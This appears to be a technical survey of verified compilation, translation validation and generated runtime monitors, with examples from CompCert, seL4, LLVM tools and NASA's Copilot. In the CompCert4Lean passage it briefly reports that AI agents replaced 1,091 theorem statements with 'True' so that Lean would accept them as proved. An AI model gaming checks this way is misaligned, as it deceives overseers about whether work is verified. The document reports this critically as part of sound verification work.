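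*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler for a small language. The coding agent Claude Code wrote both the compiler and its Lean proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Each of Axon's optimizations produces a certificate, which is examined by a checker that has been proved correct. If the checker rejects the certificate, Axon discards that optimization. The optimizations themselves have no proofs, so the agent could add a new register allocation heuristic within minutes without changing any proof.

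A checker can enforce only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Axon's allocator once used the register x18, which macOS reserves on ARM processors. An ordinary test exposed the fault, but a proof could easily have missed it, because Rinard's model of the processor describes the hardware and would not naturally include an operating system's rules.

### The Csmith experiment

Yang and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that proving a compiler correct makes a practical difference. They built Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and spent three years using it to look for compiler bugs. They used differential testing, which meant compiling each program with several compilers, running the results, and comparing the checksums they printed. When the checksums differed, the compilers in the minority were probably wrong.

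Most of the work went into ensuring that each test program had only one correct result. If a program contained undefined behaviour, two compilers could produce different results and both be correct. Csmith avoids such behaviour by analysing code as it generates it and adding run-time checks, such as wrappers around arithmetic that might overflow. Large programs worked best, and those averaging 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes in a day of testing.

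The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The table covers the two compilers they studied most closely. A compiler's middle end does most of its optimizing.

| | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 79 | 202 |
| Wrong code | 29 | 66 |
| Crashes | 50 | 136 |
| In the front end | 0 | 10 |
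| In the middle end | 49 | 75 |
| In the back end | 17 | 74 |
| Location not known | 13 | 43 |

Turning optimization off helped a great deal but didn't remove the problem, since 2 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and 9 of those in LLVM appeared even then.

CompCert had faults too. Six caused it to produce wrong code silently, and all six were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. In one of them, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from the formal model of PowerPC assembly, which did not limit the size of a number that must fit into 16 bits. The assembler rejected the result, so no faulty program ran. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover part of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong code. They never found in CompCert the middle-end bugs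 that they found in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert does less optimizing than GCC or LLVM, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. The programs Csmith generated also had no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers. Still, Csmith found bugs only in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, which is hard to explain by CompCert's smaller size alone.

The counts for GCC and LLVM are now out of date, but both compilers still have bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 60 in GCC and 62 in LLVM from 72 hours of testing, though those it describes are mainly crashes. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies systems that produce cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Such a system can prove that a binary ran correctly even when the compiler produced the wrong binary. The study collected 119 LLVM issues labelled as miscompilations.

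### What CompCert still trusts

CompCert's proof starts from a syntax tree, a structured form of the C program with its types worked out, and ends at a similar structure for assembly. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what lies outside the proof. Unproved code expands macros and simplifies the program before the proved stages, then expands some compound instructions, prints the assembly as text, and passes it to an ordinary assembler and linker after them. The definitions of C and of each processor must also be right, as must Rocq and the OCaml tools that turn CompCert into a running program.

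None of the faults they found lay in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. They blame ordinary causes, such as tedious case distinctions and too little testing. They found no fault arising from Rocq's translation into OCaml, although researchers have put much effort into removing the need to trust it. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reported another kind of fault in its notes for *CompCert 3.5* (2019). The models of two processors were wrong, so CompCert's code, though correct, had been "proved correct against the wrong specification".

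| Fault | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 treated as greater than 1 | Front end | Wrong code |
| Arguments of a multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order | Printing of assembly | Wrong code |
| Block of memory copied wrongly when certain registers coincide | Expansion of instructions | Wrong code on four processor families |
| Some instructions overwrite registers that the model lists as untouched | Processor model | Apparently none, but a later optimization could have produced wrong code with a valid proof |
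| Meaning of PowerPC's register 0 and an x86 flag | Processor model | None, because the code was correct |

The memory-copying fault matters for monitors because CompCert uses the same routine whenever a C program copies a structure, and a monitor may well keep each request in a structure. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) reports this problem in software that shuts down nuclear reactors, which represents every signal as a small structure and copies structures constantly. Berard and Kreckel have now written a pass that expands these copies and has been proved correct, in a variant of CompCert called Chamois-CompCert. The pass makes the trusted part of the compiler smaller and allows faster code.

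CompCert's proofs have also come to cover more of the compiler. They have included the parser since 2014 and bit fields, which pack several values into one machine word, since 2021. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are now proved, including all optimizations. Faults still turn up in the rest. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, released in February 2026, corrects the front end's handling of `switch` statements and some compile-time arithmetic. A month later, CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software from using a compiler.

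Someone who relies on CompCert for a monitor should therefore test the final binary as well, especially where the source uses structures, bit fields or special processor instructions. AbsInt also sells Valex, a tool that compares the final binary with CompCert's assembly for some processors.

### The costs, and why seL4 uses GCC

Code compiled with CompCert is somewhat slower than code compiled with GCC. On 64-bit ARM processors it runs at about 90% of the speed of GCC's code at the first optimization level, and programs dominated by loops over matrices do worse. The difference will rarely matter for a monitor that makes a few comparisons per tool call, but it matters more for an operating-system kernel. seL4's developers got their kernel to compile with CompCert in about 2012, and it ran more slowly.

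The seL4 developers had another reason, besides speed, for staying with GCC. CompCert's theorem applies only to programs that are safe under CompCert's definition of C, which follows the standard closely. Under the standard, programs get memory from the operating system, but seL4 is the operating system and hands out memory itself, in ways that the standard leaves undefined. The developers thought that CompCert would translate the kernel correctly, but they doubted that they could prove the kernel safe under CompCert's definition. An ordinary monitor that doesn't manage its own memory is much more likely to meet this condition.

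The third obstacle was that the two projects use different proof assistants, Isabelle for seL4 and Rocq for CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, as saying that the seL4 team could not be certain that both projects make the same assumptions about C. If they don't, the two theorems are about slightly different languages, and their inclusions can't be combined. The team instead used translation validation to check GCC's output for their kernel.

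Changing compilers unexpectedly exposed a mistake in code that the proof did not cover. The kernel needed a certain 4,096-byte structure to fit exactly into one page of memory, but nothing in the code required this. GCC had happened to place it correctly.

AI agents have reduced the work of moving a compiler's proof to another proof assistant. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the core of CompCert 3.17 to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. Someone who proves a monitor's C source correct in Lean could now use the same definition of C as the compiler's proof. However, an early audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which Lean would have accepted as proved. The team repaired them, but it has only reviewed and tested the Lean definitions against the originals, not proved that they match. CompCert4Lean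 compiles only C, so it can't be used for a monitor written in Rust or C++.

The Lean version may also reduce the loss of speed. Wang and colleagues gave an AI model 24 hours to improve each version while keeping its correctness theorem. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled with the original CompCert, while the improved Rocq version saved 2.3%. Each version had only one trial, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to Lean.

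CakeML avoids some of these problems by compiling a different language, a version of ML, which is a functional language related to OCaml. The compiler is proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4, where programmers can also prove their ML programs correct, so the two proofs share one logic and one definition of the language. CakeML also produces machine code directly, whereas CompCert leaves the last steps to an outside assembler. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) uses CakeML to compile Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside code, and some tools that generate monitors use CakeML as their last stage.

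The drawback is that the monitor must be written in ML or in a language that someone has connected to CakeML. ML programs also need automatic memory management at run time, which seL4's developers wanted to avoid in Haskell. CakeML also depends on its processor models. Monniaux and Boulmé note that it once generated MIPS instructions with numbers too large for their field, a fault much like CompCert's on PowerPC.

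## Checking each compilation with translation validation

Translation validation needs a new proof for every compilation, unlike a verified compiler, but it works with unverified compilers. CompCert checks its register allocation this way, and the seL4 developers checked GCC's translation of their whole kernel.

Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation in 1998 as an alternative to maintaining a verified compiler. Sewell (2017) traces its development in *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems*. Pnueli's compiler translated a specialized language called SIGNAL into C and also produced evidence, which a separate validator turned into a proof. Developers could then change the compiler without redoing a proof about it. In 2000 George Necula applied the idea to the optimization phases of GCC 2.7, using small, fast validators that produced no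 formal proof. A failed check served as a bug report. Most later projects followed Necula, so a tool described as doing "translation validation" may deliver a proof or only a very good test.

### Putting C and machine code into one language

In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein aimed for a proof in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They extended seL4's guarantee from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 instructions that GCC 4.5.1 produced from them. C and machine code are hard to compare directly, so their tools first translate both into a simple graph language. Each function becomes a set of numbered nodes, each of which can update variables, choose between two next nodes, or call another function. The label Ret marks the function's return, and Err marks a broken rule of C.

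The C side starts from the Isabelle model of the kernel's code that the earlier refinement proof uses. Pointers become 32-bit numbers, and access to a structure's field becomes arithmetic on addresses. Wherever C leaves an operation undefined, such as following a null pointer, the model contains a check that leads to Err if it fails. A proof in Isabelle shows that the graph refines the C model.

The old proof and the new one use the same model, so it doesn't matter whether that model matches the C standard. If GCC's binary refines the model, everything proved about the model holds for the binary. This avoids the possible mismatch between the model and CompCert's definition of C.

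On the machine side, the team used a formal model of ARM processors from Cambridge, which its developers had tested extensively against real chips. A decompiler uses this model to describe what each stretch of machine code does, and produces a proof in the HOL4 proof assistant that the description is accurate. In 2013 the final step, converting these descriptions into graphs, had no proof, but by 2017 Sewell was using a decompiler that proved this step too.

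The next tool pairs each function in the binary with its C counterpart. GCC copies the bodies of some functions into the functions that call them, so some C functions have no counterpart in the binary. The tool makes the same copies in the C graph before comparing the functions.

For each pair, the tool must prove what Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*, calls the refinement hypothesis. It depends on the calling convention, the agreement about which registers and stack positions hold a function's arguments and result. Suppose that:

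- the C function's arguments equal the values that the calling convention assigns to them in the machine;
- both functions start with the same memory;
- the C function never reaches Err.

Then their results must match under the calling convention, and both must end with the same memory. The machine code must also never reach Err, and it must restore the registers its caller relies on.

The tool may assume that the C function never reaches Err, because the earlier proof established this for the kernel. When one function calls another, the tool treats the called function as a black box and assumes only the refinement hypothesis about it.

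### One function by hand

Sewell and colleagues give a C function that averages two unsigned 32-bit numbers by returning `(i + j) / 2`. GCC translates it into three ARM instructions:

```
add r0, r1, r0
lsr r0, r0, #1
bx  lr
```

The first adds registers r1 and r0 and puts the sum in r0. The second shifts r0 right by one binary place, and the third returns to the caller. The calling convention puts *i* in r0, *j* in r1 and the result in r0. The function doesn't touch memory or any register that it must preserve, and unsigned addition can't reach Err. Writing *r*₀ and *r*₁ for the registers' starting values, only this remains to prove:

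if *r*₀ = *i* and *r*₁ = *j*, then (*i* + *j*) / 2 = (*r*₁ + *r*₀) >> 1.

All the arithmetic uses 32 bits, so sums wrap. The tool negates this statement and gives the result to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist:

*r*₀ = *i* and *r*₁ = *j* and (*i* + *j*) / 2 ≠ (*r*₁ + *r*₀) >> 1.

No values satisfy the formula. The order of addition makes no difference, even when the sum wraps, and shifting an unsigned number right by one place halves it and drops the remainder, as C's division does. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the function correct for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs.

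Suppose GCC had wrongly chosen the shift for signed numbers, which keeps a copy of the top bit. With *i* = 2³¹ and *j* = 0, the C function returns 2³⁰, but the machine code would return 2³¹ + 2³⁰. The formula would then be satisfiable, and the solver would produce values like these as a counterexample.

The proof doesn't show that the function computes an average. The C function and the machine code both return 0 when given 4,294,967,295 and 1, because the sum wraps around to 0, as it does in the 8-bit spending monitor.

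### Loops, and the search for a proof

An SMT solver can handle a function directly if there are only finitely many paths through it. If a loop always runs four times, the tool proves that the program can't start a fifth iteration and then checks the remaining paths. A loop with no fixed limit needs induction, which requires working out how the loop in the binary corresponds to the loop in the source.

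Sewell gives the example of a function that fills an array from position *x* to position 99. When GCC compiles it at the higher optimization setting, O2, each iteration of the compiled loop performs two iterations of the source loop but tests *i* < 100 only once. Skipping the second test is safe because GCC ensures that *i* is even at the start of each compiled iteration. An even number below 100 is at most 98, so *i* + 1 is also below 100. Separate instructions handle the first one or two iterations of the source loop.

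When the total number of rounds is even, the first, second and third visits to the start of the compiled loop match the third, fifth and seventh visits to the source loop. The induction step shows that, from one matching pair of visits, either both programs reach the next matching pair or both leave their loops. That involves only a few steps of each program, so the solver can check it. A similar argument covers an odd number of rounds.

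Finding such a correspondence is the hard part. A search phase proposes where the loops line up and how their variables relate, and a check phase turns the proposal into solver queries. As with CompCert's register allocation, the guarantee depends only on the check. In 2013, the first plausible proposal worked for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, and the hardest loop took 84 attempts.

The check phase is a custom program that relies on SMT solvers, so it offers somewhat weaker assurance than a proof checked entirely in Isabelle. It also doesn't recheck the copying of function bodies. Sewell later formalized the program's rules in Isabelle and found a missing condition, without which the program could in principle have accepted an unsound proof. The search phase never generates proofs that exploit this gap. The complete argument spans Isabelle, HOL4 and the custom program, and nobody has combined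 the three parts into one machine-checked theorem.

### What the seL4 binary proof covers

At the lower optimization setting, O1, the 2013 tool proved 234 of 260 pairs of functions in 59 minutes, and no proof failed. Of the 26 pairs it abandoned, 21 were routines that control the hardware, which the original seL4 proof had also left out. At O2, it proved 145 of 225 pairs and failed on 18. Staying at O1 slowed the kernel's system calls by 15–20%.

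By 2017 Sewell had reduced the failures at O2 to three, one of them a solver timeout. The run took more than four days, including almost 19 hours on a single function. *Proving compilation correctness*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the work, claims complete coverage only at O1, for the functions in the original proof.

The binary proof leaves out the assembly routines and the special memory accesses that control hardware. It also applies to the binary as a file, so the team assumed that once the kernel is loaded, its code, constants and stack start out in memory that no ordinary data occupies.

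GCC needed no changes, but the kernel did. The developers removed unused bytes from data structures, because C lets a compiler put anything in them. Later they added instructions that stop GCC from merging or duplicating certain functions. The largest job was adding a missing rule about arrays to the Isabelle model and proving that the kernel obeys it. When a program reads `p[42]`, GCC may assume that `p` and `p + 42` lie within one array, and it used this assumption to reorder memory accesses. The work took seven weeks, even though the people doing it already knew the proofs well.

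microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a 2021 post on a blog by seL4's developers, announced a binary proof for 64-bit RISC-V processors, the first for any 64-bit processor. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of a machine word, so the team had to make the solver's work much more manageable.

In September 2025 Spinale reported that the comparison tool needed updating for changes in both seL4 and GCC. Spinale was writing a replacement that would be easier to maintain and audit, and had finished its check phase but not its search phase. Spinale also aimed for it to support O2 and 64-bit Arm processors.

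There seems to be no public report that the replacement was finished in 2026. Barry (2026) describes new security proofs for 64-bit Arm as part of a push towards a "full proof stack". The seL4 Foundation presents these as proofs about the kernel's implementation code, so they don't remove the need to trust the compiler. Anyone relying on seL4's binary proof should check which kernel version, processor, compiler version and optimization setting it covers, because a result for GCC 4.5.1 gives no guarantee about a binary from a current compiler.

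### Checking LLVM's optimizations

Many compilers, including Clang for C and rustc for Rust, translate source code into an intermediate language, LLVM IR, which LLVM optimizes and then turns into machine code. LLVM's developers use a validator called Alive2 to check proposed optimizations. It encodes the original and optimized versions of a function and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the optimized version fails to refine the original.

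*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits of this approach. The solver can run out of time, especially on multiplication and division. Each check covers numbers of one fixed size, so a result for 32 bits doesn't establish the 64-bit case. Alive2 also unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so it can miss a fault that appears only in a later iteration.

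Their tool, Trivet, replaces the solver with a language model that writes Lean proofs. An ordinary program first produces the theorem and splits it into cases according to where undefined behaviour could arise. The program proves the routine cases and leaves gaps for the model, GPT-5.5, to fill. Meanwhile, the model looks for a counterexample. Lean checks the proof or counterexample, and the model may not change the theorem or add assumptions.

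Trivet proved all 74 valid optimizations in the team's September 2026 experiment and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The comparison with Alive2 was on optimizations without loops and with fixed-size numbers:

| | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid optimizations proved, of 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Invalid optimizations refuted, of 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Time for each of the 15 easier valid cases | about 8 minutes on average | under 1 second |

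The researchers chose half of these cases because Alive2 couldn't settle them within its usual ten seconds, so the counts overstate how often it fails in everyday use. The two tools complement each other. Alive2 spent two hours without proving that (*x* / *y*) · *y* ≤ *x* for unsigned 32-bit numbers, while Trivet proved it in under six minutes. On loop-free cases, a proof cost $1.47 on average with the prepared structure and $13.23 when the model had to write the whole proof without it.

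Trivet can't yet validate a compiled monitor because it handles only integer instructions, not memory, and accepts only simple loops that the optimization removes entirely. Its proofs can cover integers of every size at once, which makes it good for checking an optimization rule. But proving a rule correct doesn't guarantee that LLVM implements it correctly or applies it only where its conditions hold.

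### Checking translations from C to Rust

The same method can check a translation between programming languages. Suppose an organization has proved that its C monitor refines the policy model, then has a language model rewrite the monitor in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The proof about the C code doesn't cover the Rust program, and developers mostly check such translations by testing them. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, November 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that proves that the Rust version refines the C version.

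No existing formal definitions of C and Rust describe behaviour in the same terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares the results. The two programs may still store the same data differently. In one example, a function looks for duplicates by copying a list, sorting the copy and comparing neighbours. The C version keeps its copy in a plain array, while the Rust version uses a `Vec`, a small record that holds a pointer, a length and a capacity. The proof relates both copies to the same abstract list, which is the original list before sorting and the sorted list afterwards. Induction then shows that both loops compare the same neighbours in each round.

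One AI agent matches the arguments of the two functions. A second agent writes the proof, which the proof assistant Rocq checks. R2C2 also confirms that the second agent hasn't added assumptions, and that agent may not weaken the theorem. If it decides that the theorem is false, it must propose an input, and R2C2 runs both programs on it.

Kim and colleagues tried R2C2 on 519 C programs that a language model had translated into Rust. R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, produced counterexamples for 26 and could not check 7 because they used unsupported features. Three of the 26 translations really were wrong. In one, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit number. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the program processes only three characters. The Rust program allocates space for the same short result but processes the entire string, so it stops with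 an error. The other two differ from the C code only when memory runs out, in which case the C programs continue with a null pointer and the Rust programs stop.

Two earlier tools, VERT and RustAssure, didn't produce a valid counterexample for any of the three. VERT combines random testing with a search that follows each loop for at most 14 iterations, and RustAssure explores a program's paths using symbols in place of actual inputs. VERT passed 158 of the 519 translations and RustAssure passed 147, but neither result covers every possible execution, whereas an R2C2 proof covers executions of any length.

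A validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, with GPT-6.1 Sol used for the proofs. The median was 13 minutes and $1.09. A program with three nested loops took over five and a half hours and cost $44.31. The programs averaged 13 lines. For a 312-line image compression library, it took 12.6 hours to validate the function that reads files and 7.0 hours to validate the one that writes them.

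R2C2 works on intermediate code and not on the final binary. Reaching the binary requires three inclusions:

*B*(Rust binary) ⊆ *B*(LLVM IR from Rust) ⊆ *B*(LLVM IR from C) ⊆ *B*(C source).

R2C2 proves only the middle one. The other two hold if the Rust and C compilers are correct. R2C2 also turns off some optimizations, such as loop unrolling, to keep the two programs similar, so the code it checks may differ from the intermediate code of a production build. The guarantee also depends on R2C2's definition of LLVM IR and its descriptions of 49 Rust library functions. It covers only inputs that meet conditions the researchers chose by hand for each program. For a monitor, such a condition could exclude the request that causes a fault, so a reviewer should read the conditions along with the theorem.

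### What to make of a failed validation

If the validator produces a counterexample, the first step is to run both programs on it and check whether the source program permits that input. Of R2C2's 26 counterexamples, 23 were false alarms. In each, the C source performed an undefined operation, usually signed integer overflow, so the Rust program could correctly behave differently. The compiler had replaced the undefined operation with a defined one in the intermediate code, which made the Rust version look wrong. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none was genuine. For 65 of those translations, VERT had supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length.

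If a proof fails without producing a counterexample, the proof search may have been too weak. Most of the 18 proofs that failed for seL4 at O2 failed because the tool couldn't match up loops that GCC had rearranged, and Sewell and colleagues found no compiler faults anywhere in the kernel. Compiling at a lower optimization setting or simplifying the source can allow the proof for such a function to succeed.

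A timeout is even weaker evidence about the translation. Sewell and colleagues used two solvers, and one of them, Z3, timed out on many of the larger problems that the other solved. Trying another solver or an AI-written proof is therefore worthwhile before changing the code.

Still, a failure without a counterexample can come from a real fault. The one invalid optimization that Trivet couldn't refute replaced a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times with the multiplication *x* · *n*. The two can differ because LLVM has a special value called poison for the results of certain invalid operations. If *x* is poison and *n* is 0, the loop never uses *x* and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model used up its five attempts without finding this case. Until someone explains a failure, the correct compilation of that function belongs on the list of the guarantee's unproven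 assumptions.

A validation can also succeed without showing anything about the binary. One start-up function in seL4 evaluated the expression `0xf << 28`, which is undefined in C, every time it ran. The C version therefore always reached Err. Since the refinement hypothesis assumes that it never does, any binary would have passed. Sewell caught this only because the tool also checks that a function's assumptions can all hold at once. This check is worth looking for when choosing a validator.

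## Generating a monitor and proving the generated code

Much of the difficulty in translation validation is working out how two differently arranged programs correspond. This is easier when a generator writes the monitor's code from a policy in a small language and always arranges it the same way. Each part of the policy then has a known place in memory, and the verifier can automatically construct the relation between the policy's states and the code's. As a result, people rarely have to invent the invariants that took most of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof.

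### Copilot's streams and the C it generates

NASA engineers use Copilot, a language embedded in Haskell, to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. (It is unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant.) A Copilot program works on streams, which are endless sequences with one value per tick of a clock. Some streams carry sensor readings, and the program computes others from them. When a chosen true-or-false stream becomes true, the program calls a trigger, a function that the surrounding software supplies.

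Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use a thermostat as their example. Its sensor reports temperatures from −50 to 100 °C as a byte. The program averages five values, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C, and turns it off above 21 °C. Its main stream *s* starts with five made-up values so that there is always something to average:

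*s*(*n*) = 19.5 for *n* < 5, and *s*(*n* + 5) = *temp*(*n*) · 150/255 − 50.

The average at tick *n* is the mean of *s*(*n*) to *s*(*n* + 4).

Copilot accepts a program only if each value depends on a limited number of past values, so the generated C needs a fixed amount of memory. Here the C code has an array *b* of five numbers, an index *j* that marks the oldest one, and a function called `step`. At each tick, `step` averages the array and calls a trigger if necessary. It then overwrites the oldest number with the new temperature and advances *j* by one, returning to 0 after 4.

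Suppose the first two readings are 150 and 95, or about 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C. The first raises the average to 23.2 °C, so the next call to `step` turns the heating off. The second lowers the average to 20.5 °C, and `step` calls neither trigger.

### Proving that the two stay in step

Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which checks the generated C for each Copilot program. It aims to show that both versions call the same triggers with the same arguments at every tick, whatever the sensors report. The proof uses a bisimulation. Label each step of either version with the trigger calls it makes. A relation between model states and program states is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates *s* and *c*:

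- for every step from *s* to some *s′*, there is a step with the same label from *c* to some *c′* related to *s′*;
- for every step from *c* to some *c′*, there is a step with the same label from *s* to some *s′* related to *c′*.

Forward simulation requires only the second condition, which gives refinement. If the starting states are related, the two conditions together give equivalence, so the generated monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations.

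For the thermostat, the relation at tick *n* is

*s*(*n* + *i*) = *b*[(*j* + *i*) mod 5] for *i* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

It holds at the start because all five values on both sides are 19.5. After one tick, *n* and *j* have each moved forward by one. Four of the five equations follow from the old ones because `step` did not change those array positions. The fifth holds because *s*(*n* + 5) and the value `step` has just written to the array both equal *temp*(*n*) · 150/255 − 50. The triggers agree because both versions average the same five numbers.

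CopilotVerifier does this automatically. It compiles the C to LLVM IR and runs `step` once with symbols in place of values. It then gives the resulting equations to an SMT solver. The thermostat needs 5 small proofs for the starting state and 44 for a tick, 30 of which show that the program stays within its array. The generated code has no loops or recursion, so `step` always finishes. The solver can't express the final induction from one tick to an endless run, so that part relies on the general theory of bisimulation.

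### What the verifier found and what it leaves out

The verifier exposed faults in Copilot's generator when its developers tried it on Copilot's own test examples. Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports. Some of the faults only stopped the C from compiling, but one made the program access memory outside an array. In another, the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero in C but 0 in Copilot. A monitor that used this function to check for a positive balance would have accepted an empty account. The developers have fixed all eight faults. Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory faults.

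The project took just under a year. The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, and the team added 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. Most programs need no extra annotations. For a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft, the only substantial proof took less than a second.

That proof was quick partly because the verifier treats floating-point operations as unknown functions. It checks that both versions apply the same operations in the same order, without reasoning about the results. This is sound, but it can reject correct code. If the Copilot program divides 150 by 255 at run time and the C compiler does the division at compile time, the verifier can't prove that the results agree.

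The verifier also can't discover facts that need induction. In one example, a stream alternates between 1 and 0 and serves as the index into a two-item array. The verifier starts from an arbitrary state, in which the stream might hold 7, so it can't show that the index is valid. The programmer can declare that the value is always below 2, but the verifier then assumes this without proof, so anyone reviewing such a monitor should ask for the list of declared properties.

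The trusted computing base includes the symbolic simulator's model of LLVM IR and the library that defines what Copilot programs mean. Scott and colleagues have no robust way to test that library beyond careful engineering and comparison with Copilot's interpreter. The trigger functions must also not modify the monitor's memory. The C compiler is also trusted, and the verifier checks unoptimized code, but the deployed code may be optimized. CompCert could close that gap. When Copilot's developers tried it, it did not support many of the processors their users needed, but it has since added support for some of them.

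Vélus is a verified compiler for Lustre, a stream language similar to Copilot. It builds on CompCert, and a single theorem covers compilation to assembly for all programs. Scott and colleagues judged that a verified compiler for Copilot would require far more resources than they had.

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center used the verifier on monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, they combined the verifier's proof with randomized tests for crashes and for limits on time and memory.

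### From a proof about physics to a run-time check

Whether a robot's next move is safe depends on physics, so its policy model has to describe motion as well as decisions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks from a safety proof about such a model. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) translates those checks into machine code.

The example is a robot driving towards an obstacle at distance *d*. It has top speed *V* and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The model lets it choose any speed from 0 to *V* if *d* ≥ ε*V*, and otherwise requires it to stop. At speed *v*, the robot travels at most ε*v* before its next decision. Since ε*v* ≤ ε*V* ≤ *d*, it can't hit the obstacle. The test robot has a top speed of 25 cm/s and ε is 0.22 seconds, so it must stop if it is less than 5.5 cm from the obstacle.

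The model permits many speeds and doesn't say which to choose, so an ordinary, unproved controller makes the choice. ModelPlex generates the condition for accepting it. It starts from the statement that some run of the model's controller leads from the current values to the proposed ones. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X then replaces each piece of the model with arithmetic until only a formula remains. Writing *v*⁺ for the proposed speed, its main part is

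(*d* ≥ ε*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*) or *v*⁺ = 0.

Each replacement is a proof step, so together they prove that the model permits every choice that satisfies the formula. If a choice doesn't satisfy it, the program uses a fallback that has been proved safe, in this case stopping.

A second formula checks the physics. If *t*⁺ seconds have passed and the measured distance is now *d*⁺, it requires

0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*⁺).

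The monitor requires only that the robot still have enough room for the rest of the interval. If it required the exact distance that the model predicts, it would constantly raise false alarms, because real sensors are never exact. ModelPlex takes the looser condition from an invariant in the safety proof.

These formulas use real numbers, which processors don't, so VeriPhy represents each number by a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. A sum that overflows becomes "infinity". A comparison can be true, false or unknown, and the program accepts a choice only if the comparison is true. The same method would fix the spending monitor. With 8-bit bounds, 60 + 200 would become infinity instead of 4, the test against 100 could not be true, and the monitor would deny the request.

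KeYmaera X proves that the model and the checking program are safe, assuming real-number arithmetic. Isabelle proves that the computed bounds always contain the true values, and HOL4 proves that a CakeML program implements the checks. CakeML's verified compiler then produces the machine code.

Using several provers leaves gaps between them. Bohrer and colleagues translated some definitions from Isabelle to HOL4 by hand. Their proof assumes that an unverified arithmetic solver is correct and that the unverified controller can't write to the checking program's memory. It also assumes that the user-supplied drivers, which read sensors and move motors, work as specified.

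In one test on the real robot, a faulty controller jumped to top speed near an obstacle. The checking program took over when the robot was about 4.6 cm away, and it stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare.

### When the world leaves the model

When the controller makes a bad choice, the fallback replaces it and the safety guarantee still holds. The safety theorem no longer applies if the physics check fails, which can happen because the obstacle has moved or a sensor is wrong. VeriPhy's program then leaves its control loop and reports a violation, after which the user's own code may brake as a best effort. Mitsch and Platzer explain that a fallback can be guaranteed safe only if there is a limit on how far reality departs from the model.

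This happened often in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which applied VeriPhy to a simulated car following a planned route. The table shows how often each check failed with the slowest of three similar steering controllers, and how often the physics check failed with amateur human drivers.

| Course | Average speed | Controller check failed | Physics check failed | Physics check failed, human drivers |
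|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.32 m/s | 0.1% | 8.23% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 3.95 m/s | 1.0% | 3.95% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

The car never violated its safety condition. But on the fast course the physics check failed about two-thirds of the time, so the evidence of safety there comes from the simulation, not the proof. Anyone judging a similar system should ask how often its assumptions held in operation.

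A spending monitor could use the same kind of check by comparing its record with the bank's balance after each payment. An unexplained difference would mean the monitor has been using incorrect data or money is leaving the account without going through the monitor. The fallback is simpler than for a robot, because denying every payment keeps spending within the limit even when the monitor no longer has a reliable balance.

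### VeriMon and rules about time

Some policies concern the order and timing of events. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used Isabelle to prove the correctness of VeriMon, a monitor for such policies. Copilot generates new code for each policy, but VeriMon reads the policy as input, so one proof covers every policy it supports.

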